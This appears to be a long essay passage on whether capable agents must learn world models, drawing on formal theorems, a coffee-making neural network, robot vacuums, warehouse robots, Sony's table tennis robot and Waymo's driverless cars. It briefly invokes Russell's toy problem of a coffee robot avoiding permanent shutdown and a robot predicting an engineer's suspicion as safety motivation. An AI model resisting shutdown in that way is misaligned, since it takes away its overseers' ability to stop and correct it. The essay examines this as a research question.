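Real robots do well at some goals and fail others completely, so their worst failure rate is 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then gave them either-or goals. Every agent failed some goals completely.

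The method still recovered fairly accurate models. With questions at a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the setting to 600 only lowered the error to 0.155 for the agents trained on 500 steps, because longer questions can't reveal what an agent never learned.

Each agent in the experiment planned using transition probabilities it had estimated from experience, though the extraction program saw only its choices. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can recover a model an agent already has, even if the agent often fails, but they are not evidence that a robot trained to imitate people would have such a model.

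### From simple tasks to any task

The proof requires the agent to be competent only at simple either-or goals, up to *n* for each transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns certain sets of simple tasks must know enough to generalise, in principle, to any task in the environment. A planner with all the transition probabilities can calculate the chance that any plan will succeed, including plans for goals that nobody trained the agent to pursue. Richens and colleagues also suggest that many abilities associated with human intelligence, including social cognition, could have grown out of simple goal-directed behaviour in this way.

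Even if housework were one of these sets of tasks, that would not justify the worry about coffee robots, because "any task" means any task in the same environment, and the environment contains only the states that the goals range over. If the states describe where the cups, the kettle and the coffee are, the recovered model covers those things, along with whatever people do in the kitchen that affects the goals. Similarly, the maintenance robot has to know where the engineer is likely to be, because finding the engineer is part of its goal, but that goal does not require it to predict whether the engineer will be suspicious or what the engineer will do after work.

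The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which fits a real kitchen poorly. Nobody can unbreak a cup, and a permanently switched-off robot can't return to work. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments with permanent shutdown, the whole issue in Russell's toy problem. An agent may still learn about such events, but the theorem doesn't prove that it has to.

The world model is also only implicit, and Richens and colleagues say they do not prove that the agent plans with it. An agent could have policies for thousands of goals that together reveal every transition probability, yet have no process for combining those probabilities into a plan for a new goal. The information would still matter for safety, because an outsider could extract it and give it to a planner. The extraction method can also miss knowledge, since an agent with a good model may plan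 so badly that its choices don't reveal the model. Researchers who can examine a robot's network directly may find predictions that they could not infer from its behaviour.

### What a fixed list of chores demands

Even the theorem's simple goals are very unlike chores. The test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so testing each with 50 tries could take 100,000 either-or goals. In a kitchen, one such goal might be to carry the carafe across the room ten times and drop it either at most three times or more than three times. An owner wants the robot never to drop the carafe, and a robot can be excellent at that without being able to judge which of those two outcomes is more likely.

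In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call this class of goals unnatural and ask how much an agent must know to pursue a single goal perfectly. They measure knowledge in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. They assume that the agent always takes the same action in the same state and that all environments are equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, the best policy for any one reward carries information about the environment equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

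With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies. For any environment in which one policy is best, swapping the labels on some actions produces an equally likely environment in which another policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits provide almost no information about most of them.

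The exact figure depends on treating all environments as equally likely, but there are only 5²⁰ policies of this kind here, so one can never carry more than 46 bits. A robot with ten chores and a separate policy for each could carry at most 464 bits, or about a quarter of a bit per probability. A real kitchen has far more states, which makes the proportion smaller still, because the information per state stays the same while the number of probabilities per state grows. These figures strongly support the view that a fixed list of chores requires only a sketchy model, at least for robots that don't also have to handle unfamiliar requests.

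In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, reach a similar conclusion for agents with many tasks. An affordance is an action that is likely to have its intended result in the current state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that an agent that performs well on most of a range of multi-step tasks must have an accurate model of its affordances, but the proof does not require the model to be accurate about anything else.

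A partial model can also be more useful than a full one. A robot that considers 20 actions at each of five steps has 3.2 million sequences to search, but if only five actions are worth considering at each step, it has 3,125. Khetarpal and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, using a text-only language model to predict the result of each action. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, the robot never finished the task within ten steps when it planned over all actions. When the language model first listed the possible actions, the robot finished in five steps on average. With a perfect list, it needed two. But a robot that omits a necessary action from its list will never find the solution.

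These tests are small, with results averaged over four runs, and they concern how the robot used its knowledge. The language model that made the predictions had learned from a large amount of text on many subjects, and Khetarpal and colleagues limited only the questions they asked it. The theorems set a minimum on what a competent agent must know but no maximum, so a robot built on such a model may know far more than its chores require.

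Lu and colleagues show that an agent can know some parts of an environment much better than others. Their method uses the true transition probabilities to check which transitions an agent predicts well. For those transitions they prove a tighter bound than the original, 0.67% instead of 5.31% in one comparison at a depth of 100. They then let an agent learn a 625-cell maze by wandering randomly. When they put a key and a door at places where the check had succeeded, the agent took nearly the best route to both. When they put a pen and paper at places where the check had failed, it often got stuck going in circles, so its performance on the first errand was poor evidence about the second.

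### Randomness and hidden states

Some of the theorem's restrictive assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below 0.5. This limit matters because an agent that flipped a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about its environment. Below 0.5, partly random agents still have to learn their environment, though the recovered model is less accurate.

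Cifuentes also weakens the requirement for breadth. In the bolt example, the two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure in ten pulls. Cifuentes uses goals with only two permitted sequences, such as loosening the bolt three times in a row or failing to loosen it eight times in a row. For agents that don't choose at random, competence at these simpler goals is enough to recover the model, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. This counts somewhat against the reassuring reading, because an agent can have a full model while being less general than Richens and colleagues assumed. But the goals still require the agent to predict which outcome is more likely for every transition in the environment, and a list of chores doesn't include goals of that kind.

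Cifuentes extends the theorem to worlds with hidden states, such as a kitchen where a robot can't see inside closed cupboards, but the extension tells us little about household robots. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, one of the best strategies is to choose the right opening action and then move at random until the required events happen. This works because the goals have no deadline, whereas a task like making coffee before lunch does. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result fails for goals defined by what the agent observes, because if every state looks the same, the agent can do as well as possible while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

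### Average performance and separable tasks

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a requirement that fits such robots better. An agent's average shortfall over some set of tests must be small, but the agent can choose at random and can fail some tests completely. When the true state is hidden, the tests are bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. An agent that does well on average must rarely bet on the less likely outcome when the odds are clearly uneven. These bets show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. To recover the probability itself, a researcher has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds.

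Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. A closed cupboard looks the same whether the robot took the last filter yesterday or somebody restocked the shelf this morning. If the two histories require opposite bets about what the robot will see inside, a robot that treats them alike must lose at least one. A competent household robot therefore has to remember some of what has happened in the house, including what people did if its tasks depend on that.

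Nayebi also proves a result about tasks that fall into separate blocks. For example, some of a robot's tests might be about crockery and the rest about what its owner will do next. Nayebi shows that a robot with low average shortfall must keep in memory the distinctions that matter within each block, and calls this informational modularity. This doesn't imply that the network stores the two kinds of knowledge in separate places, or that an engineer could remove one and leave the other.

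The strength of this requirement depends on how often each kind of test comes up. Some pairs of histories call for opposite bets, with the more likely outcome having at least a 75% chance. On a test from a given block, the probability that the robot's memory confuses such a pair is at most 3 times the average shortfall, divided by that block's share of the tests. With an average shortfall of 1%, the limit for a block that makes up half the tests is 6%, so the robot has to know that subject well. For a block that makes up 1% of the tests, the limit is 300%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%. A robot whose tasks depend on predicting people only one time in a hundred could have an excellent average record while knowing almost nothing about people. But its owner could not rely on that ignorance if those few tasks were important enough for the builders to train and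 test separately.

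## Coffee-making by a small neural network and by patients with brain damage

In theory, a robot with a fixed list of chores needs only a rough model of its surroundings. The psychologists Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built something close to an example long before the theorems were proved. They trained a small neural network to make instant coffee and tea, as a theory of how people carry out familiar tasks.

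They started from a problem that the psychologist Karl Lashley raised in 1951. A routine can't be a simple chain in which each action triggers the next, because the same action can lead to different ones. After stirring a cup, a person may reach for the sugar, reach for the cream or take a sip. Looking at the cup doesn't always show which comes next, since coffee with sugar looks the same as coffee without. A person or machine making coffee therefore has to keep track of which steps are done.

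### A network with 50 hidden units

The network worked in a simulated kitchen. At each step it received a list of features of the object it was looking at and the object in its hand, such as "packet, foil, untorn". It also had two instruction inputs, one for making coffee and one for making tea, which came on only at the first step. The network could choose among 19 actions. Seven moved its gaze, for example to the spoon. Most of the others, such as picking up, pouring and stirring, applied to whatever it was looking at.

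Between the inputs and the actions were 50 hidden units, each with a value between 0 and 1. These units also received their own values from the previous step, which gave the network a memory. If *x*ₜ is the list of inputs at step *t* and *m*ₜ is the list of 50 hidden values, then

*m*ₜ = σ(*W* *x*ₜ + *U* *m*ₜ₋₁),

where *W* and *U* are tables of connection strengths and σ squeezes each total into the range from 0 to 1. A third table converts *m*ₜ into a score for each action, and the network takes the action with the highest score. The three tables together hold about 5,400 numbers, roughly a fifty-thousandth as many as Drexler's translation network.

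Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on correct sequences of actions, a form of behaviour cloning, and did not train it to predict how the kitchen would look next. A typical coffee sequence had 37 steps and a typical tea sequence had 20. The coffee task had four versions, with sugar before or after cream and from a packet or a bowl, and the tea task had two. They also added 267 single-step examples, one for every possible arrangement of the objects, to teach the network which actions were plausible in each. For instance, it can't put something down with an empty hand.

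Although the network was small, it needed a great deal of practice. Training ran for 20,000 passes through this material, including 160,000 demonstrations of each drink, though the network was already choosing correctly after about half of that.

In 300 test runs, the trained network made no errors. It made coffee in all 100 runs that began with the coffee instruction and tea in all 100 that began with the tea instruction, although it had to retain the instruction long after the input had gone. In the other 100 runs, which had no instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, depending on the random initial values of its hidden units.

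The network's only record of what it had done was in the activity of its hidden units. Adding sugar from a packet involves the same actions and objects in both tasks, and the 50 hidden-unit values followed nearly the same path in each, shifted slightly depending on the drink. A similar shift depended on whether there was already sugar in the cup. Botvinick and Plaut then retrained the network to act as a waiter with three regular customers, one who took no sugar, one who took one spoonful and one who took two, and it again made no errors.

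The network had a memory, as Nayebi's proof would lead us to expect when identical views require different actions. But it did the task without comparing the predicted results of different actions, so it had no need to plan. Botvinick and Plaut did not test whether an observer could recover predictions from the network. Any implicit world model it had would have been about packets, cups and spoons, since its inputs contained nothing else.

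The simulation also left out most of what makes making coffee hard for a robot. The network received the feature "spoon" instead of a camera image, and every attempt to pick up a spoon worked. Its success therefore shows how little is needed to order the steps of a routine, but not how much knowledge seeing and gripping require.

### Slips and breakdowns

People make characteristic mistakes in familiar tasks, especially when distracted. William James described absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner but undressed and got into bed. To imitate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's hidden values after each step. With a little noise, the network usually performed whole subtasks correctly but at the wrong time. It added sugar twice, left it out, or put cream in the tea, although its tea recipe didn't include cream. The odds of adding cream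 to the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more common one.

The cause of a mistake often came several steps earlier. Suppose the sugar is already in the cup and the network is adding cream. Noise can push the hidden values towards the pattern that normally means there is no sugar yet. This makes no difference while the cream is going in, because the actions are the same either way. Once the cream is in, the next step is either adding sugar or drinking, and the network adds sugar again.

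The two patterns are most alike in the middle of a subtask, so noise can most easily turn one into the other there. Botvinick and Plaut predicted that interrupting people halfway through adding the cream would cause more mistakes than interrupting them at the end. This is surprising, because the choice has to be made at the end. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed the prediction in an experiment in which people made coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions.

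With much more noise, the network's behaviour became disorganised. In one run it sipped the plain hot water, opened the cream but put it down without pouring any, and took the lid off the sugar but used none. It then poured in the coffee, picked up the spoon and put it down without stirring, drank, and signalled that it had finished.

Some people behave like this after brain damage, and their condition is called action disorganisation syndrome. In 1991 Myrna Schwartz and colleagues described a patient, HH, making instant coffee at breakfast. They counted the actions that didn't belong to any completed subtask, such as opening a carton and then abandoning it. About a month after the disorder began, roughly half of HH's actions were of this kind, and the proportion fell gradually over the next month. In the network, the proportion rose from 1% at a noise variance of 0.10 to 11% at 0.30 and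 58% at 0.50.

The network resembles patients less closely in the kinds of mistake it makes. In studies of patients with the syndrome, about 30–40% of errors were omissions and about 20% were actions in the wrong order. At a noise variance of 0.20, 77% of the network's errors were omissions and 15% were actions in the wrong order. The network did reproduce the finding that omissions make up a larger share of errors in people who make more errors overall, which an earlier model did not.

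### A hierarchy of goals

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published that earlier model in 2000. It makes coffee with a hierarchy of units called schemas. A schema for the whole task is at the top, schemas for parts of the task, such as adding sugar, are below it, and single actions, such as picking something up, are at the bottom. Goals control which schemas can become active, and a higher schema stays active until its sub-goals are achieved. The packet and the bowl are two ways of reaching the same goal, so the model explicitly represents what they have in common.

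Cooper and Shallice built this structure into their model by hand, and Botvinick and Plaut asked how anybody could learn it. They also used the waiter example to argue against the model. A single schema for adding sugar can't vary the amount by customer, but three separate schemas would not reflect how much the three versions share. They conceded that designers could extend hierarchical models to handle such cases.

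Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* with a detailed comparison of the two models. They defended the traditional view that schemas and goals cause behaviour, against the view that these are only convenient descriptions of it. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in the same issue of *Psychological Review* with *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*. They called the critique careful and constructive but argued that it treated superficial details of their program as theoretical commitments and underestimated what recurrent networks in general can do. Cooper and Shallice (2006) held to their position in a short rejoinder, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*.

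Two of the objections to the network are serious if it is meant as a theory of people. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the network learns in an implausible way and cannot explain why human behaviour is directed at goals. It proposes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of from a record of correct actions. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when circumstances changed and made choices that depended on more than how often steps had occurred together.

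The tendency to slip between subtasks doesn't settle the dispute, because a hierarchical account can explain it too. In *The Goal Circuit Model*, Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal explain it by noting that the steps within a subtask belong together, while the step that follows a subtask differs from one task to another. Something similar happens in the network.

Many researchers still favour a hierarchy. Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, use coffee-making to argue that most routine tasks need control at several levels, with an overall goal kept in the background while sub-goals come and go. They may be right about people, but not every system that makes coffee needs separate levels, since the network made coffee without them. This is true even if the network is a poor model of human psychology, because a machine need not make coffee the way people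 do.

### When the task changes

Botvinick and Plaut limited their claims to routine behavior. They thought planning, problem-solving, noticing and correcting errors, and coordinating several tasks would probably require additions to the network. Planning in particular seemed to need "some means of forecasting the outcome of one's actions", which is a world model, and might also need a memory for particular events. They accepted that people sometimes act on explicit goals, but speculated that even problem-solving might consist largely of familiar, general-purpose routines.

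The hierarchical coffee model was also a model of routine. It came from a theory that Donald Norman and Shallice proposed in 1986, in which well-learned schemas compete to control familiar actions and a separate supervisory system intervenes when a task is new or difficult. So both sides held that something outside their models of coffee-making handled new tasks.

The network has no input that could represent a kettle, so somebody would have to add that input and retrain the network. Training it on a new drink alone could overwrite the old ones, which is why Botvinick and Plaut mixed all the tasks together in training. After a mistake, the network tends to drift back into a sequence it has learned, which can look like recovery. But it has no process for checking whether the coffee came out right, and in some runs it left out the sugar, drank the coffee and stopped.

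The network can handle some variety if its training covered that variety, as with the waiter's three customers. Botvinick and Plaut also argued that such networks can apply what they have learned to similar situations, much as someone who knows other fast-food restaurants will know what to do in a Wendy's. They had found that the network learned a new task faster if it already knew a related one, though this transfer was between tasks that share objects and actions.

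### Routines, memory and intelligence

Evidence from people also suggests that routine action relies on something separate from other mental abilities. Botvinick and Plaut cite studies in which people whose brain injuries had impaired their ability to form new associations quickly, including people with amnesia, could still learn sequences gradually through repetition. Gradual learning is enough for a kitchen where everything stays in its place. But if somebody moved the filters yesterday, remembering the new place after seeing it once takes the kind of memory that these injuries damaged.

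HH's difficulties show that the ability to carry out a routine can itself break down, but we can't judge from the record of abandoned actions how well HH could reason. Better evidence on reasoning comes from three patients whom Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described in the journal *Brain* in 1991. All three had head injuries that affected the front of the brain, but they scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of simple errands, which included buying a few items such as a loaf of brown bread, finding out some facts, and being at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop except to buy something. The patients did much worse than healthy people, working inefficiently and breaking rules. In a second test, they had to divide a limited time among several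 simple tasks, and they typically spent too long on one of them.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but failed to bring it back to mind later without a prompt from their surroundings. People seldom have to do this when making instant coffee, because the open packet and the spoon on the counter prompt the next step. A shopper running errands for an afternoon has to do it constantly, since nothing in a bakery is a reminder to be somewhere else in five minutes.

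Varied errands therefore depend on an ability that intelligence tests largely miss. Wozniak stressed the years of learning behind making a cup of coffee, but these patients had that learning and good test scores and still could not manage a shopping list. A machine could get part of this ability from a to-do list and an alarm clock, neither of which involves any knowledge of people or institutions. The patients show only that general reasoning is not enough for errands. To show that errands don't need it, researchers would have to find people who reason badly but run errands well in unfamiliar places, or build a machine that does the same.

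## Single-purpose machines, from robot vacuums to driverless cars

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks set out to build robots that could work in ordinary offices without general reasoning. Most mobile robots of the time built a detailed description of the room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks had watched insects with almost no brain cross difficult ground in Thailand, and concluded that a robot could do without the description by looking at the room again whenever it needed information.

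Brooks named the resulting design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers that all run at once, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles. Another makes it wander, and others might follow walls or explore new rooms. A higher layer can override a lower one, but no layer needs information about what the others are doing. A robot called Herbert used this design to find and collect empty cans in office corridors.

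A robot like Herbert needs very little memory if its surroundings show what it should do next. If its hand is empty, it looks for a can, and if its hand is full, it takes the can away. Making coffee takes more memory, as it did for Botvinick and Plaut's network. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his later explanation that a robot like Herbert may contain "partial models of the world". Brooks objected to explicit goals and to a complete model that tracks every object separately, though people often describe him as rejecting world models altogether.

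Brooks later co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum in 2002. Early Roombas drove in spirals and straight lines, turned when they hit something, followed walls and backed away from stairs. They kept no map, so they crossed some patches of floor many times and missed others. This was good enough because dust stays where it is and a missed patch does no harm.

Later vacuums do keep a map. They use a laser or a camera to estimate their position while recording which patches of floor are clear, and iRobot added this to the Roomba in 2015. The map is a small world model, because the vacuum uses it to predict whether it can move into the next patch or will hit a wall. The vacuum can also use the map to plan a route in neat rows, find its charger and then carry on where it stopped. Mapping made vacuums more efficient at the job they already did. The map covers walls and furniture but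 not the people who live there.

Because robot vacuums know so little, they can fail to notice when something has gone wrong. Brooks's 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* describes a Roomba that runs over dog mess and keeps going with its brushes spinning. Brooks knew of no robot that would notice if the roof blew off the house it was in. In 2021 iRobot began selling a Roomba with a camera trained to recognise dog mess and avoid it. This dealt with the most notorious accident but didn't give the vacuum a general ability to detect problems.

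### Warehouses and open water

Brooks wrote in the same essay that nobody had managed to automate picking items off warehouse shelves, despite the money to be made from it. Companies have since done it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. They judged that two of the tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and navigating underwater, had reached full commercial use. None of the household tasks had got beyond the laboratory.

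Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items out of storage and puts them into compartments at close to human speed. It has to hold a bag of sweets more gently than a book. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that handles 600 items an hour fails six times an hour at a 99% success rate, but only once every 100 minutes at 99.9%.

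The chief executive of Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company, describes 99.9% reliability as a requirement for being allowed in the building. According to Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026), the company reached that level by building a "harness" around its AI model, and expects better models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. Some of the reliability customers see therefore comes from engineering around the model, so it isn't a measure of what the model knows.

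These robots also depend on people to set up the conditions they work in. Vulcan handles a wide variety of objects, but Amazon keeps people out of the zone where it works, so Vulcan doesn't need to be taught to predict them. When Vulcan can't manage an item, it calls for human help. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

Robots that navigate often work in places nobody has arranged for them. Small submarines inspect pipes and cables, and thousands of driverless trucks haul material around mines. Rivière and Denain attribute this success to the fact that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Engineers can also rely more on simulation, because they don't have to model contact forces accurately. Working on the seabed is difficult, but it requires even less knowledge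 of people than working in a warehouse.

These physical jobs do not require broad ability. The claim that broad training is the most efficient method has better support, at least for harder jobs. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the most difficult tasks they studied starts from a pretrained model. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a pretrained and fine-tuned model matched or beat specialists trained on one task nearly every time. But they note that purpose-built systems already work well for the simpler tasks that companies have automated.

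### A table tennis robot that beats professionals

Table tennis is a more demanding test of a narrow machine because the opponent tries to make every shot difficult. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot built by Sony. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three other devices measure its spin by tracking its printed logo. Every 32 milliseconds, a neural network uses the state of the robot's eight joints and recent measurements of the ball to set a target position and speed for each joint.

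Sony trained this policy entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Each practice episode was a single shot, beginning with a ball coming towards the robot and ending when the robot hit the ball, missed it or was about to collide with something. The reward depended on whether the robot missed, hit the ball without returning it, or returned it. For some policies, a particular spin or placement increased the reward. A second network, the critic, estimated how well the policy was doing. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only noisy measurements like those from real cameras.

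Dürr and colleagues call this method model-free because the policy chooses a stroke without predicting and comparing the results of several. The knowledge of physics is in the simulator, which calculates gravity, air resistance, the curve that spin gives the ball, and its bounce off the table and racket. Sony needs the simulator only for training. During a match, a separate planner looks ahead only to make sure that the arm can stop without hitting itself or the table.

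Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has no model of its opponent. Sony therefore couldn't train it to win, because simulated matches would have needed realistic simulated people. Instead, Sony trained it to make good returns. The training represented human players only as a collection of incoming balls, with the speeds and spins that people produce. In April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players under official rules but lost to both professionals it faced.

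Sony then added shots from matches against professionals to the training data, enlarged the network and fitted stronger motors. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026, including all four it played under outside umpires. One of them was Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world among women, who found it very hard to play an opponent that mind games didn't affect.

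The improved rally policy has about 4.5 million weights. Its inputs describe only a ball and the robot's own body, so it could not represent a cup or a kettle. Dürr and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could work in manufacturing and service robots, but those jobs would require training new networks because Ace's skill would not transfer. Ace shows that a machine can win a physical contest against people without understanding them. It is weaker evidence about housework, because a rally involves one ball and a table of known size, and a good return seldom depends on anything that happened more than a second or two earlier.

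### How a driverless car predicts people

Passengers expect a driverless car to cope with people around it who may do almost anything. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented service. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars are classed as Level 4, which means they drive themselves without human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

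The car first has to detect what is around it. Cameras capture colours, signs and signals. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures distances, and radar measures how fast things are approaching or moving away. Neural networks combine these measurements to estimate where each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian is and how it is moving. The car compares the scene with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights.

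It then forecasts where everybody will go. For each road user, a network typically produces several possible paths with a probability for each, based on how that person has been moving, the layout of the road and what others nearby are doing. It might give a cyclist approaching a junction a 70% chance of going straight on and a 30% chance of turning right. In Waymo's public dataset for research on this problem, the task is to predict the next eight seconds of movement from one second of past movement.

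Forecasting a few seconds ahead is enough for most purposes because a car can usually stop in that time. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 3.4 seconds and 22 metres. At 65 mph it takes a little over seven seconds. Looking much further ahead would add little, since the forecasts become less accurate and the car will have made new ones by then.

Finally, the car plans a path, typically by predicting the results of many possible paths and scoring them for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside a parked bus and has a 10% chance of stepping out. If the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian steps out, it has a 50% chance of hitting them, so the risk of a collision is 5%. Slowing down would almost remove the risk and delay the car by three seconds, so the car slows down.

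Some of these forecasts depend on what the car itself does. If it edges into a gap, the driver behind may let it in, but if it waits, that driver may close the gap. A system that makes such forecasts plans with a world model that includes people. In this respect, a driverless car resembles Russell's coffee robot more than a vacuum, a warehouse arm or Ace does.

But the model covers little about people except how they move. A network may learn that pedestrians looking at their phones step out more often than those who have seen the car. This is close to a fact about what pedestrians know, but the network can learn it from the angle of their heads, without representing their beliefs. The car also has to deal with an institution, traffic law. For that, its model needs to include only what the rules permit and what drivers do at a red light, not who makes the rules or how to influence them. The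 model may predict that a person standing in the road will block the car, but not that a regulator will withdraw the operator's permit next month, and an eight-second forecast gives the car no way to plan against the regulator.

### What the crash figures show

Waymo's cars do this limited kind of prediction reliably. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (one per 1.5 million miles, compared with one per 270,000 miles for humans) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The reduction was much larger for some kinds of crash than for others.

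| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| With another vehicle, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| No other road user involved | 72 | 2 |

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists matter most here, because avoiding them depends on predicting what people will do. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because many of them happen when somebody drives into the back of a Waymo car. The car may be unable to do much about this even if it predicts that the driver behind won't stop in time. The abstract of *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, is consistent with this. It reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers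 did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often.

The IIHS study also provides a check on Waymo's own numbers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's longer record. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, they crashed 4% more often than people.

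Both comparisons involve adjustments that could be slightly wrong. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, for example, and Waymo corrects for this using a national estimate that may not fit every city. Such errors are too small to explain the gap. The results apply only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates, and other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

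A low crash rate is limited evidence that driverless cars understand people well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. A car that constantly watches in every direction and keeps to the speed limit would avoid many crashes even if it predicted people's behavior less well than an alert driver does. Much of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from constant attention.

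### Scenes that cars rarely meet

Constant attention does not help a car that can't interpret what its sensors detect. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have occurred about 27 times in Waymo's whole record, which gives a network few examples to learn from. Brooks's tumbleweed and loose polystyrene are rare events of this kind, and there are too many others for engineers to list.

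Developers have turned to general models for help. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving system that combines a fast network for sensor data with a vision-language model, which it trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving. The vision-language model is meant for rare and complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle. If the lane beside the fire is clear, a system that only looks for free space might drive past, but a model that has learned about fires from text and pictures can indicate that the car should go another way. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released a 32-billion-parameter vision-language-action model for driverless taxis and other mobile robots. It has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Drexler's translation network.

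Driving systems can also practise in simulations generated by general models. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. The simulator can produce a tornado or an elephant in the road, and the camera and lidar readings a car would receive. Nvidia released a generative world model alongside its driving model. Like Ace's physics simulator, these models can stay in a data centre while the car drives, so a broad simulator doesn't by itself give the car a broad world model. The car acquires only what its own networks learn from the practice, and most of that will be about driving.

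Waymo's remote staff are another source of general knowledge. A car that meets a confusing scene can send them a question, and they can answer or suggest a path. The car's software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that this was safe. So many requests came in at once that some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion.

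These developments give some support to Aguirre's view that reliable driving takes extensive knowledge of the world. A service that has to cope with fires, floods and power cuts needs that knowledge, whether it is held in the car, in a simulator or by its staff. But it is mostly knowledge of physical hazards and of how people behave on roads, which doesn't bring a car any closer to writing a convincing fraudulent email.

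A vision-language model trained with Gemini may well have learned about fraudulent emails too, because the text it learned about fires from also covered nearly everything else. Driving doesn't require knowledge of fraudulent emails. The cars that IIHS studied had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they drove those miles before Waymo described its vision-language model, although outsiders can't tell when Waymo first used such models in its cars. A company could try to do without a general model by training only on road scenes and generating the rare ones artificially. But it would have to pay for a great many scenes to cover what a general model has already learned, and the cheapest way to generate them would probably be to use another general model.

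## Generalist agents trained on games, chat and robots

Sony's table tennis robot would need a new network for a second job, whereas a generalist agent uses one network for all its tasks. That network might hold many separate skills, or each skill might improve the others and help with tasks the network wasn't trained on. Only the second possibility would support the by-product claim, that learning to act produces broad ability.

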